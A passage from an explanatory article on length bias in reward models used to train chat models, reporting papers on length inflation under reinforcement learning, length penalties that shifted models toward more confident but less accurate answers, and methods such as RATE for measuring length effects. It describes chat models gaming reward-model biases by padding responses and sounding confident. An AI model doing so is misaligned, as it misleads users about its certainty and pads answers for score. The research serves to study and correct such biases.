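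Three changes narrowed the gap. The first was naming the labels "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "1" and "0". When every example fits both the punctuation rule and the sentiment rule, only the label names indicate which rule the user wants. The gap was also smaller with 32 examples than with eight, and when the feature occurred in 20% of the examples and predicted the label 90% of the time. At that rate, a prompt of 32 examples has about six with the feature and often no counterexample, so the gain must come partly from the examples without the feature.

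The experiment used early models and artificial features, and newer models may behave differently. It also did not cover features on which the label depends. Deleting such a feature from the prompt's examples would be a mistake. A sensible prompt for NLI would instead include negated hypotheses with each of the three labels.

### Answer length in reward models

The problem of necessary features also arises in a different kind of classifier, the reward models that developers use to train chat models. A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses, each labelled with the one people preferred, and then train the chat model to produce responses with high scores. People tend to prefer longer responses, partly because these contain more information, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself.

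In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a 2026 paper on length-biased rewards, standard reinforcement learning doubled the average response length of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward by length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the added length was unnecessary.

Some style features of responses are similar to "!!". *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats both exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and length as biases. A reward model can usually ignore exclamation marks, but the invariance assumption fails for length whenever shortening a response removes something the user needed. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the judged quality of a response into its desirability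 and its "information mass". A response full of trivial detail may be as long as one that explores the question in depth, but only the second deserves credit for its length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a developer penalizes length regardless of content. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a fixed amount per token. With the strongest penalty, these averages changed:

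| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the decline in trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain the decline as a shift from one biased feature to another, because expressions of doubt take up words and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. This fits the rise in confidence, but the shorter answers may also have left out reasoning or facts that the model needed to answer correctly.

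A correction can also look successful because opposite errors cancel. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that removes the overall correlation between length and reward. Across five reward models, the average size of that correlation on a set of general instructions fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared responses to the same prompt after the correction, the four strongest models favoured shorter ones. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer ones. One adjustment could not fix this because the correct effect of length varies, as the correct effect of negation does in NLI.

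Several recent methods try to separate length from content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) trains the reward model on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. The first kind discourages the model from rewarding padding, and the second trains it to judge content when length doesn't help. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) instead adapt the length correction, arguing that longer responses are not always preferred. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless list this method among five that lowered the true quality of responses in at least one reported setting.

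A tester can measure how much a reward model depends on length by having a language model rewrite responses at a different length. The rewriter may also correct typos or change the tone, which biases a comparison between the original and the rewrite. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites each response twice. Suppose a short response scores 2.0, a longer rewrite scores 2.8, and a rewrite of that back to the short form scores 2.3. The tidier prose added 0.3, and the effect of length is 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5 instead of 0.8. This works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of length. The second condition is doubtful when a longer version adds facts.

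Reber and colleagues also note that lengthening short responses and shortening long ones can have different average effects, so a tester should report both. Neither average measures how much length *should* matter. To find that out, people would have to compare the same rewrites. The developer could then match the effect of length on the reward model's scores to its effect on people's judgments for each kind of prompt, as effect matching requires.

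Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show that a correction worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The same reward model can improve one chat model and make another worse, because each produces different responses during training. They recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two chat models, and measuring accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length. They reviewed 30 published corrections for length and other biases, and found none with enough of these measurements reported to rule out a shift to another bias.
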